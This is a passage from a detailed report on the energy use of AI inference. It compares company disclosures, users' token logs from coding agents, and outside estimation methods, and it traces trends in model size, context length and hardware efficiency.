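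Google's public summary, *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, describes the responses as better at the end of the year than at the start. If so, the energy saving didn't come from worse answers, which matters when estimating the energy needed to answer a question of a given difficulty. The size of the models is still unknown.

People sometimes confuse the 33-fold fall in energy with two larger falls in carbon emissions. The emissions Google assigns to each kilowatt-hour, after crediting its purchases of clean power, fell from 135 to 94 grams. Together with the fall in energy, this cut emissions from electricity 47-fold. Emissions from other sources, mainly making the hardware, fell 36-fold, and total emissions fell 44-fold. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, wrongly describes the 47-fold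 fall as a reduction in energy.

### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI's only comparable figure comes from a sentence in a June 2025 blog post, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed it as a real number to compare with the much higher estimates then circulating, but noted that a lot was missing.

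Altman gave no system boundary or method. He also didn't specify the models, the period, or the length of a typical query, or say whether "average" meant a mean or a median. The two could differ greatly, because the longest and heaviest requests raise a mean but have little effect on a median, which is what Google reported. The gap between 0.34 and 0.24 Wh is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT uses more energy than Gemini for the same question.

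In 2025 the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its dense model Mistral Large 2, done with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues report the assessment's figures for a 400-token reply from Le Chat, the company's assistant: 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted and 45 millilitres of water consumed. Mistral's disclosure has the advantage over the other two of giving the reply's length.

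Those figures don't include the electricity used for the reply, and estimating it from emissions requires a rate per kilowatt-hour, which can vary widely. Google's 2024 rate was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour with clean-power purchases credited and 345 without. At those rates, 1.14 grams would correspond to 12 or 3.3 Wh. Both estimates would be too high if part of the 1.14 grams came from making the equipment, which life-cycle assessments normally include. Google's 0.03 grams per prompt is nearly 40 times lower than Mistral's figure, but differences in accounting, electricity supply and reply length could explain much of the gap.

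### Disclosures since 2025

Newer figures are hard to find. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), which announced Google's June 2026 report, gives no new figure for a Gemini prompt, although Google's total electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report itself repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold reductions from the earlier study. In late October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still used 0.24 and 0.34 Wh for an ordinary chatbot answer. Google's measurement was then 17 months old, and Google had reported a 33-fold reduction over just 12 months.

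Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data, according to *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026), a critical briefing by a climate analyst. The briefing came out about two weeks after 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. Joshi writes that the filing does discuss energy as a business risk, including exposure to changes in natural gas prices and competition with other buyers for gas.

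A California law required large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy by November 2026. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change* (2026) reports that neither had published a carbon report before then. Anthropic was preparing its figures with Watershed, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026).

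These reports are unlikely to help much in estimating energy per query, because they measure carbon for a whole company. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports generally have no separate line for AI. Some of the computing that AI companies rent may count as supply-chain emissions. California had planned to require companies to report those the following year, but a federal appeals court blocked that part of the law.

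### What users' logs record

Customers can count the tokens they use but can't measure the energy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a log on the user's computer of every call to the model. Each entry gives token counts for new input, cache writes (new input that the server processes and stores for later calls), cache reads and output.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own records in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. An agent calls the model again after each tool result, and every call includes the whole history so far.

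| Kind of token | Share of total | Average per call |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 96% | about 220,000 |
| New input, including cache writes | 3.6% | about 8,000 |
| Output | 0.4% | about 900 |

The averages in the last column are his totals divided by 14,000 calls. They imply that in a typical call the model had a context as long as a couple of novels and wrote a page or two in response. Hausfather estimates that an ordinary chat exchange involves about a thousand tokens.

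Claude Code writes several log lines for a single reply and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up the lines overstates the total by a factor of about 2.2. Hausfather removed these duplicates. He also found that Claude, which was helping with the analysis, had counted two copies of every file. Couch, who used the same kind of log, checked his counts by calculating what the tokens would cost at Anthropic's list prices. His total of $480.64 was within a dollar of the figure from a separate tool.

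### From tokens to watt-hours

Hausfather's best estimate is that his eight weeks of use took 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt. The estimate combines a count of tokens with an assumed energy per token, because Anthropic publishes no figure for the latter. He tried three sets of published conversion factors, from Watershed, Couch and a tool called claude-carbon, and all gave results between 70 and 330 kWh.

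With 96% of the tokens being cache reads, most of the uncertainty comes from how much energy a cache read takes compared with processing the same token afresh. Hausfather took 10% as his main assumption and tested 1% and 25%. His results lie close to a straight line:

energy ≈ 60 + 1,080 × r kWh,

where r is the energy of a cache read divided by that of a fresh input token. The 60 kWh is for new input and output, and the 1,080 kWh is what the cached tokens would have taken if the model had processed them from scratch every time. The last column in the table follows from this equation.

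| Cache read ÷ fresh input | Total energy | Per prompt | Share due to cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | 60 Wh | 15% |
| 10% | 170 kWh | 150 Wh | 64% |
| 25% | 330 kWh | 290 Wh | 82% |

Rereading old context accounts for little of the electricity at 1% and most of it at 25%, and the log is consistent with both. Without caching, the equation gives 1,140 kWh, nearly seven times the main estimate, so reusing stored results must save a lot of energy under any of these assumptions.

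The 10% comes from Anthropic's prices, which were a tenth as high for cache reads as for new input. Prices are a weak guide to energy. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic launched new models in September 2026 with cache reads at $0.25 per million tokens and new input at $10, a ratio of 2.5%. Repeating Hausfather's calculation with that ratio would give about 90 kWh instead of 170 for the same work. The new models may reread context more efficiently, or Anthropic may just have changed its pricing. The agreement between the three sets of factors is also weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because both Couch's and claude-carbon's rely on prices.

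For 220,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens, Krupp and colleagues' equation for Mistral-Small-2603 gives 5.6 Wh for processing the input and 1.7 Wh for rereading it while writing the reply. Caching avoids only the 5.6 Wh, so a cached input takes 23% of the energy of a fresh one (1.7 ÷ 7.3). With a 100-token reply, the share would be 3%. These percentages don't transfer directly to Claude, because the equation describes a much smaller model serving one request at a time, and 220,000 tokens is slightly beyond the range of the tests. They do suggest that Hausfather's range is reasonable, and that no fixed percentage can be right for every call, since the energy for a cache read depends on how much the model then writes.

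### Comparison with Couch

Couch, a software developer, made a similar estimate in January 2026 and got a much lower figure per session, with a median of about 41 Wh in Claude Code. The median session involved 24 requests (5 messages from him and 19 tool results) and 592,439 tokens.

His energy factors start from Epoch AI's estimate that a query to GPT-4o with about 100,000 input tokens and 530 output tokens takes 40 Wh. To split this between input and output, he assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token, matching the ratio of Anthropic's prices:

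input rate = 40 Wh ÷ (100,000 + 5 × 530) tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million tokens.

Output then takes 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Scaling by price again gives 39 Wh per million tokens for cache reads and 490 Wh for cache writes. Couch calls the method "napkin math" and chose the long query to get a pessimistic figure. Epoch AI's estimate for a query with 10,000 input tokens would have given an input rate of about 200 Wh per million tokens. The requests in his median session averaged roughly 25,000 tokens, much closer to the 10,000-token case, so by his own method the 41 Wh figure could be up to double the correct value.

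Hausfather's median session took about 600 Wh. Most of the difference is in the amount of text.

| | Ordinary chat | Couch, median session | Hausfather, median session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | about 1 | 24 | over 100 |
| Tokens processed | about 1,000 | 592,000 | about 10 million |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 41 Wh | 600 Wh |
| Energy per million tokens | 240 Wh | 69 Wh | 60 Wh |

Hausfather's session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's and processed 17 times as many tokens. Their rates per token are close, partly because both assumed that a cache read takes a tenth as much energy as fresh input. The chat column combines Google's energy figure with Hausfather's estimate of a typical exchange and is only a rough guide.

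Hausfather compares his results with two other estimates. Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher, calculated that a heavy user sending 24 agent queries a day would use 2.4 kWh, close to Hausfather's average of 3.0 kWh. A calculator by the writer Andy Masley gives about 459 Wh for a 100,000-token session with Claude Opus, which is about 75 times Hausfather's rate per token. Masley may be counting the session's text once, while the logs include it again at each call. That would make the two estimates much closer than they appear.

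Among these comparisons, only Luo and colleagues measured energy directly, recording 830 Wh per task for a coding agent running without batching. A commercial service with full batches should use less energy per token, although its models are probably much larger.

Couch also described a check against Anthropic's overall power use, suggested by Josh You of Epoch AI. Couch's usage comes to about 75 Wh per dollar of tokens. At annual revenue of about $10 billion, that implies an average of 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You's own rough estimate of Anthropic's power use was more than 80 megawatts. The check rules out a hundredfold error, but both numbers depend on loose assumptions, and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than customers who pay list prices.

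### Context length in actual use

Google's figure and the two logs describe different activities, and they differ by a factor of several hundred. One of Hausfather's prompts used about 600 times as much energy as a median Gemini prompt, because each of his prompts led to about 12 model calls and each call used an estimated 12 Wh, roughly 50 times the Gemini figure. The average call processed over 200 times as many tokens as a chat exchange, so it used less energy per token.

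Context length therefore probably has little effect on the energy used for chat. Agents, however, repeatedly make calls with contexts as long as those tested in the experiments. Caching eliminates most of the prefill for these calls, but the context must still be reread during decode. It isn't possible to determine from the logs whether this rereading takes a small share of an agent's energy or most of it.

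Neither log represents typical use. Hausfather writes that he uses the latest tools more than most people and is probably far along the tail of the distribution. Some of his sessions ran several agents in parallel on large data sets, and his heaviest day took an estimated 11 kWh, nearly four times his average. Couch spends much of his working day running two or three agents at once. The median session can also be a misleading guide to one person's total use. Couch's median day took 1,300 Wh, as much as 32 of his median sessions, which suggests that a few very long sessions account for much of his total. The two logs don't show a trend between January and July 2026, because they come from different people doing different work.

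Estimating how much agents add to a service's energy use requires knowing what proportion of prompts are agent prompts, which no company has published. If each agent prompt uses 150 Wh, as Hausfather estimates, one for every 600 chat prompts would use about as much energy as all the chat prompts together. This would roughly double the mean energy per prompt but barely change a median calculated in Google's way.

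Public collections of conversations and agent sessions give a broader picture than one person's log. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, last revised in September 2026, bases its typical workloads on three of them: shared chatbot conversations, request records from services running Qwen models, and a set of coding-agent sessions. People who share their conversations may not be typical either, but their data include light users. The dashboard's figures for energy per token in closed models are still estimates.

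## Outside estimates for closed frontier models

Without direct measurements, outsiders estimate a closed model's energy use from what they can observe or guess, such as its likely size, its speed, its price, or the behaviour of similar open models. Several estimates for a short chat message fall between 0.3 and 0.4 Wh, but they rest on different assumptions and diverge for long inputs and newer models.

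### A calculation from model size

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, used about 0.3 Wh. The calculation starts from a guess at the model's size. Epoch AI thought GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 billion. To be cautious, it took the top of that range and assumed that a quarter of the parameters were active. For a 500-token reply, this gives:

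arithmetic = 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations

chip time = 10¹⁴ ÷ (989 trillion per second × 10%) ≈ 1 second

energy = 1 second × 1,500 W × 70% = 1,050 J ≈ 0.3 Wh

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 1,500 watts is its peak power plus a share of the server and data-centre overhead, and the average draw is assumed to be 70% of that.

The weakest input is the 10% utilisation, which Epoch AI inferred partly from prices. At full speed, a rented H100 could generate a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B for about 22 cents, but hosting companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made almost no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak 8-bit speed. That is equivalent to about 13% of peak 16-bit speed, which is reasonably close to 10%. Any profit margin would mean higher utilisation and less energy per query. Epoch AI says other plausible assumptions give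 estimates as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh.

The estimate was a tenth of the widely quoted 3 Wh that Alex de Vries published in 2023, but most of the difference comes from different assumptions rather than efficiency gains. De Vries assumed 2,000 output tokens instead of 500, and 175 billion parameters instead of 100 billion. If energy is proportional to both, those two assumptions account for a factor of seven.

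For long inputs, Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 tokens and 40 Wh with 100,000. Processing 10,000 input tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for the weights, twenty times as many as writing the reply. At 10% utilisation this alone would use 6 Wh, so Epoch AI must have assumed that chips process input about three times as efficiently as they write output. That is reasonable for prefill. Splitting the two totals into a part proportional to input length and a part proportional to its square gives these approximate figures in watt-hours:

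| Input tokens | Reply | Weights, on input | Attention, on input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Nearly all the estimated energy at 10,000 tokens depends on the guessed number of active parameters, but at 100,000 tokens half of it depends on a second guess, that GPT-4o uses full attention with a width and depth typical of a model its size. If most layers used a sliding window or sparse attention instead, the total would fall towards 20 Wh. Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't know whether OpenAI used such a design, and that Google almost certainly had something better than full attention in its million-token models.

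Epoch AI says that with quadratic scaling, a million-token input would use around 100 times as much energy as a 100,000-token input. The split above gives a factor of about 54, because the arithmetic with the model's weights grows only tenfold. The 40 Wh figure applies only the first time the model reads the input. Couch's estimates for coding agents started from this figure, so they depend on the same guesses about GPT-4o's size and attention.

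### Throughput on full servers

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, started from how fast a busy server writes text, which avoids having to guess its utilisation. They first put the median query at 0.34 Wh, then lowered it to 0.31 Wh in the version published in *Joule* in 2026, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. Their formula is

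energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ server's tokens per second.

NVIDIA published throughput figures for several open models on fully loaded H100 servers. Oviedo and colleagues combined these with a power draw centred on 70% of the server's 10.2 kW maximum, a PUE mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, and a median reply of 300 tokens. They drew 10,000 random combinations to get a range. As a rough check, if a server drew 7.1 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.2 and wrote about 2,300 tokens per second across all users, each 300-token reply would use 0.31 Wh.

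The 0.31 Wh estimate combines results for three open models of more than 200 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B. Half the simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* and Oviedo and colleagues both give GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples of models in this class. The estimate uses no data from either model, so it applies to them only if they resemble the three open models in size and efficiency. Both closed models also date from 2024.

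In the individual results, active parameters alone do not reliably predict energy use. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, so Epoch AI's method would put DeepSeek-R1's energy use at about an eleventh of Llama's. Oviedo and colleagues got 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.39 Wh for Llama. They got only 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8×22B, which has about 39 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 needed ten GPUs instead of eight, and the serving software may not yet have suited its design well.

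For long reasoning, Oviedo and colleagues raised the median reply to 5,000 tokens, and the median energy rose 13-fold to 3.91 Wh. The increase follows mostly from the formula, in which energy is proportional to output length unless throughput changes. The benchmarks covered replies of up to 4,000 tokens, so they held throughput constant for longer ones. They note that this probably underestimates the energy, and Chung and colleagues' measurements of long reasoning answers support this.

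The median also understates the energy an operator would need to supply. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion short queries would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. That is more than twice the median, partly because a few long replies raise the mean and partly because the figure includes an extra 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking.

All these results assume 500 input tokens. Oviedo and colleagues say prefill would use substantially more energy at around 100,000 input tokens, and their study excludes long-context management and tool use. Their 0.31 Wh estimate therefore neither supports nor contradicts Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh.

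### The 4- to 20-fold overstatement

Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The range comes from a handful of comparisons, which they adjusted to 8-bit precision where they could:

| Source of the higher figure | Model | Higher figure | Oviedo and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |
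| AI Energy Score, a public benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| De Vries | average ChatGPT query | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 9 |
| International Energy Agency | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 4 |

The higher figures assume one request at a time, without batching or software designed for fast serving. The batching experiments described earlier found savings of the same order, so the conclusion is sound for short chat queries. All the authors work for Microsoft, which runs data centres for AI, but they used public data. Independent measurements under heavy load are even lower, with two finding 0.04 and 0.05 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, although these cover only the GPUs.

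The choice of method can have a large effect on a company's estimated emissions. For a hypothetical company, Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* calculates 54 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using a benchmark that runs one request at a time, but 3 to 4 tonnes using the most detailed data available. However, not every high estimate should be divided by a factor of 4 to 20. An agent may use a lot of energy because it makes a hundred calls, and better batching assumptions won't reduce the number of calls.

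### Estimates from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated energy for 30 models, including many closed ones, from how quickly each responds to customers:

energy = (wait for first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × power per request × PUE.

The times come from public speed tests. The power depends on a hardware class that Jegham and colleagues assigned to each model. They put flagship models of undisclosed size in the "Large" class (eight GPUs), "mini" models in "Medium" (four) and "nano" models in "Small" (two). They also assumed that eight requests share the hardware. By their figures, a request to a Large model on H100s draws roughly 0.7 kW while it runs, including data-centre overhead.

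A GPT-4o query with 100 input and 300 output tokens uses an estimated 0.42 Wh. With 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens, the estimates are 1.8 Wh for GPT-4o and 39 Wh for the reasoning model o3. The input affects these estimates only through the wait for the first token, which may also include time spent in a queue.

Every flagship model on the same hardware is assumed to draw almost the same power, so a model that takes twice as long appears to use twice the energy. Batching makes that inference unreliable, as it did in Krupp and colleagues' attempt to match Mistral's service. A larger batch can slow each reply while reducing the energy per request, and the formula would then give a higher estimate even though energy use fell. Jegham and colleagues chose a batch of eight because most services start replying within a second, but Chung and colleagues measured servers running hundreds of chat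 requests together.

Applying the method to open models provides a check, because other researchers have measured them. The figures are for short queries:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements under heavy load, GPUs only | 0.04–0.05 Wh | 0.21 Wh | ×4–5 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 Wh | 0.39 Wh | ×4.3 |
| Jegham and colleagues | 1.10 Wh | 1.99 Wh | ×1.8 |

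The speed-based estimates are far too high for both models and understate the effect of size. The 70B model is in the Medium class and the 405B model is in the Large class. This difference in class raises the assumed power by a factor of about 1.8 and accounts for nearly all of the estimated size effect.

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same architecture and differ only in how Meta trained them, so each token should take the same energy on the same hardware. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short query takes 1.10 Wh on Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh on Llama 3.3, and that a long query takes 11.6 Wh and 1.6 Wh. The services probably ran the two models differently, but the formula does not show whether the faster service also used less energy. Any difference of less than about sevenfold between the estimates for two closed models could also come from how the services run them.

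The hardware assignments are uncertain too. GPT-4o mini was slower on OpenAI's service than on Microsoft's, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips. Their statistical tests compare energy figures calculated from the assumed hardware, so the tests confirm that the two services ran at different speeds but not which chips they used. The claim that GPT-4o mini uses as much energy as GPT-4o, or slightly more, is weak because it depends on the A100 assumption.

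### Parameter counts, prices and open substitutes

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes the method behind the calculator of the same name, which also counts hardware manufacturing. According to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, the calculator's makers found that energy per token rises linearly with parameter count in open models, and they extend that line to closed models using leaks and cost estimates. Rincé and Banse call the parameter counts of closed models "educated guesses". The measured exponents for dense models were mostly well below 1, so a linear fit may overstate energy use when the closed model is much larger than the open models used for the fit.

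The OpenGateLLM service uses EcoLogits, and its documentation, *environmental footprint*, lists the inputs to the calculation as total and active parameters, output tokens, response time and the electricity mix. Input tokens are not included, so a long document can raise the estimate only by lengthening the response time.

Price-based methods assume that a model with a higher price per token uses proportionally more energy. Hausfather's article at Skeptical Science reports that the claude-carbon tool infers about 0.3 J per token for Anthropic's small Haiku models and 2 J for the large Opus ones. The sevenfold gap may be roughly right, but profit margins can distort it, as they can for cache reads. Epoch AI points out that price also depends on speed, since a company can serve a model at a lower price by generating its tokens more slowly.

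CLEER, the method behind Sustainable AI Group's dashboard, uses open models as substitutes for closed ones. Its developers ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, processing over 425 million tokens on known hardware. They match each closed model to the open models closest to it in observed performance, then use the measured power curves to estimate a range of energy per token. This replaces a guess at parameter count with measurements, but it assumes that models that perform alike also use similar amounts of energy. The converse does not always hold, since Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B share a design but can perform very differently from one service to another.

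CLEER also gives every model the same number of tokens. That makes sense for comparing energy per token, but it hides any tendency of newer models to write more before answering.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* works backwards from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per median prompt. Its defaults for a large cloud company are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens. Google didn't publish token counts, so Bistline and his co-authors assumed that a prompt and its response total about 500 tokens and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. Their factors reproduce Google's figure for 375 input and 125 output tokens. If the median exchange had 200 input and 300 output tokens, both factors would be about a third lower.

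The white paper then multiplies the result by PUE, although Google's 0.24 Wh already includes data-centre overhead. This double-counting adds 10% to the estimate with the default PUE for a large cloud company, and 45% in the paper's worked example. The paper acknowledges that fixed factors underestimate the energy used by long-context and agentic work.

The white paper also compares energy per task across different uses of AI. Hausfather describes the range as more than five orders of magnitude, from thousandths of a watt-hour for classifying a text to 50–500 Wh for an agent that makes 5 to 50 calls to a frontier model. (The white paper's own summary gives the range as "more than two orders of magnitude".) Bistline and his co-authors estimated the reasoning and agent figures by scaling up a chatbot figure using ratios from AI Energy Score, which runs one request at a time. The comparison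 shows that the type of task matters a lot, but it can't show the effect of model size because the model, the amount of text and the number of calls all vary between tasks.

### Newer and larger models compared

The table collects what the methods imply about larger or newer models. The figures from Jegham and colleagues are for short queries.

| Source | Comparison | Change in energy | Main cause of the estimated change |
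|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | De Vries's ChatGPT query to GPT-4o | ÷10 per query | fewer assumed tokens and parameters, newer chip |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B to 405B | ×4.3 per query | measured throughput |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | ÷3.9 per query | response speed, assumed chip |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | ×2.2 per query | response speed |
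| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | ×16 per query | response speed |
| Jegham and colleagues | o1 to o3 | ×1.6 per query | response speed |
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ÷2 per prompt | response speed |
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* | GPT-5 nano to full GPT-5 | ×3–4 per prompt | probably hardware class |
| EcoLogits | twice the active parameters | about ×2 per token | assumed straight line |
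| claude-carbon | Claude Haiku to Opus | about ×7 per token | price |
| CLEER | closed model to its successor | depends on the open models matched | observed performance |

The Claude and GPT-5 rows come from a chart that takes its estimates for closed models from Jegham and colleagues' work. The GPT-5 range may not be independent evidence that larger models use more energy, because their paper *How Hungry is AI?* assigns a Large model about 3.5 times as much power per request as a Small one. If full GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano fell into those classes, their estimates would differ by about the reported amount even if the models responded at the same speed. In the chart, reasoning also appears to raise energy per prompt by roughly another factor of ten, so a high estimate for GPT-5 may depend more on how long the model reasons than on its size.

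None of these methods tests whether larger closed models use more energy. Epoch AI and EcoLogits assume they do, since both use parameter count as an input. Jegham and colleagues make the same assumption through their hardware classes, and price-based tools rely on the assumption that prices track energy use. The defaults in Watershed's white paper include no size effect, because they assign the same energy per token to every model on a large cloud. Oviedo and colleagues have evidence of a size effect, but only in open models.

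The estimate for GPT-4.5 comes closest to being informative. Jegham and colleagues put it in the same class as GPT-4o, so the sixteenfold difference between the two models' estimates comes from speed alone. That difference is larger than the sevenfold gap between the two Llama 70B models, so GPT-4.5 probably did use more energy per query than GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues attribute this to inefficiencies in its architecture, but a much larger model would also respond slowly, so speed alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

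## Trends in model size, context, efficiency and total power

Comparing outside estimates from different years shows little about how energy use has changed. Related quantities are better documented, including the parameter counts of open models, the number of tokens that services process and the power capacity of data centres. Together they explain much of the growth in total energy use, but the effect of model size is still partly a guess.

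### Open models have grown in total but not per token

Developers of open-weight models publish both total and active parameter counts. The table lists successive flagship models from four companies, with parameters in billions.

| Developer | Model | Year | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 72 | 72 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 | 22 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 | 17 |
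| DeepSeek | V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 |
| Mistral | Large 2 | 2024 | 123 | 123 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 2025 | 675 | 41 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1,000 | 32 |

Total parameter counts have kept rising. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Performance*, a dashboard of serving tests, lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion.

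Active parameters have not kept pace with total parameters. They rose only in DeepSeek's family, by a factor of 1.8, while the total rose by a factor of 2.8. Alibaba and Mistral cut theirs by two thirds or more when they switched from dense models to MoE, a reduction that a company can make only once. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, still uses more parameters per token than any model in the table.

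Qwen3.5 does about a quarter as much arithmetic with its weights per token as Qwen2.5 72B, but its weights take up 5.5 times as much memory. Energy use per token has probably fallen by less than the active parameter count, since Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, used more energy per token than a dense 32B model.

### Closed models shrank and have probably grown again

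Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the growth in model size had reversed. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. In December 2024, he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

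OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it would take to serve GPT-4 on NVIDIA's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. He thought the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

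Erdil attributed the smaller models mainly to demand. Once running a model takes up much of a company's spending, the company can save money by training a smaller model on more text or distilling a large model into a small one. Reasoning models add to this incentive because they write much more text. He also cited a change in scaling theory, after researchers learned that developers were making models too large for the amount of training text. Correcting this caused a one-time reduction in model size.

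He didn't expect the shrinking to continue, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast, but indirect evidence suggests that models have grown. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half the price as gross margin while Moonshot sells at close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost almost four times as much to run per token, and Epoch AI infers that it is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters.

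In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have around 450 billion active parameters. He assumes that one parameter in eight is active, which would put the total at 3.6 trillion, twice the estimate for GPT-4. His estimate is a guess based on prices and assumed profit margins, and he had put the active count at 650 billion until Anthropic released new information in December 2026.

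### Context windows and tokens processed

GPT-4 launched with context windows of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Less than a year later, in February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 1 million tokens. The maximum seems to have grown more slowly since then. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) still used a context length of 1 million tokens for its new benchmark of coding agents.

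The context people actually use has grown more recently. Quilici and colleagues write that long, multi-turn agent sessions have multiplied since November 2025 and now dominate traffic on commercial services. In their benchmark, servers can reuse stored results for more than 95% of the input, close to the 96% in Hausfather's log.

Total token volume has risen about tenfold a year. Epoch AI cites Google's statement that its platforms process 1.2 billion tokens per second, and an estimate by the research group Exponential View of about 5 billion per second for all providers. Both figures had grown at roughly that rate. They very likely include input as well as output tokens, and they don't show which models processed the tokens. Many of Google's tokens probably come from short search summaries.

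Use inside technology companies is much heavier than ordinary chat. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. Hausfather averaged 57 million a day and considered himself an extreme user, but his use may be less unusual among technology workers than he supposed. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

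Epoch AI calculated the world's serving capacity by assuming that all of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips installed by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6. For requests with 1,000 output tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Making the input 16 times as long thus cut output by a factor of 40.

In the same analysis, capacity at a fixed model size and context length grows 3.4-fold a year, so a complete shift from the shortest to the longest requests would offset about three years of growth. But this assumes that all input is processed from scratch. Agents reuse earlier processing for most of their input, so the real effect should be considerably smaller.

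### Efficiency of hardware and software

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, the same computation takes 29% less energy after one year and about half as much after two.

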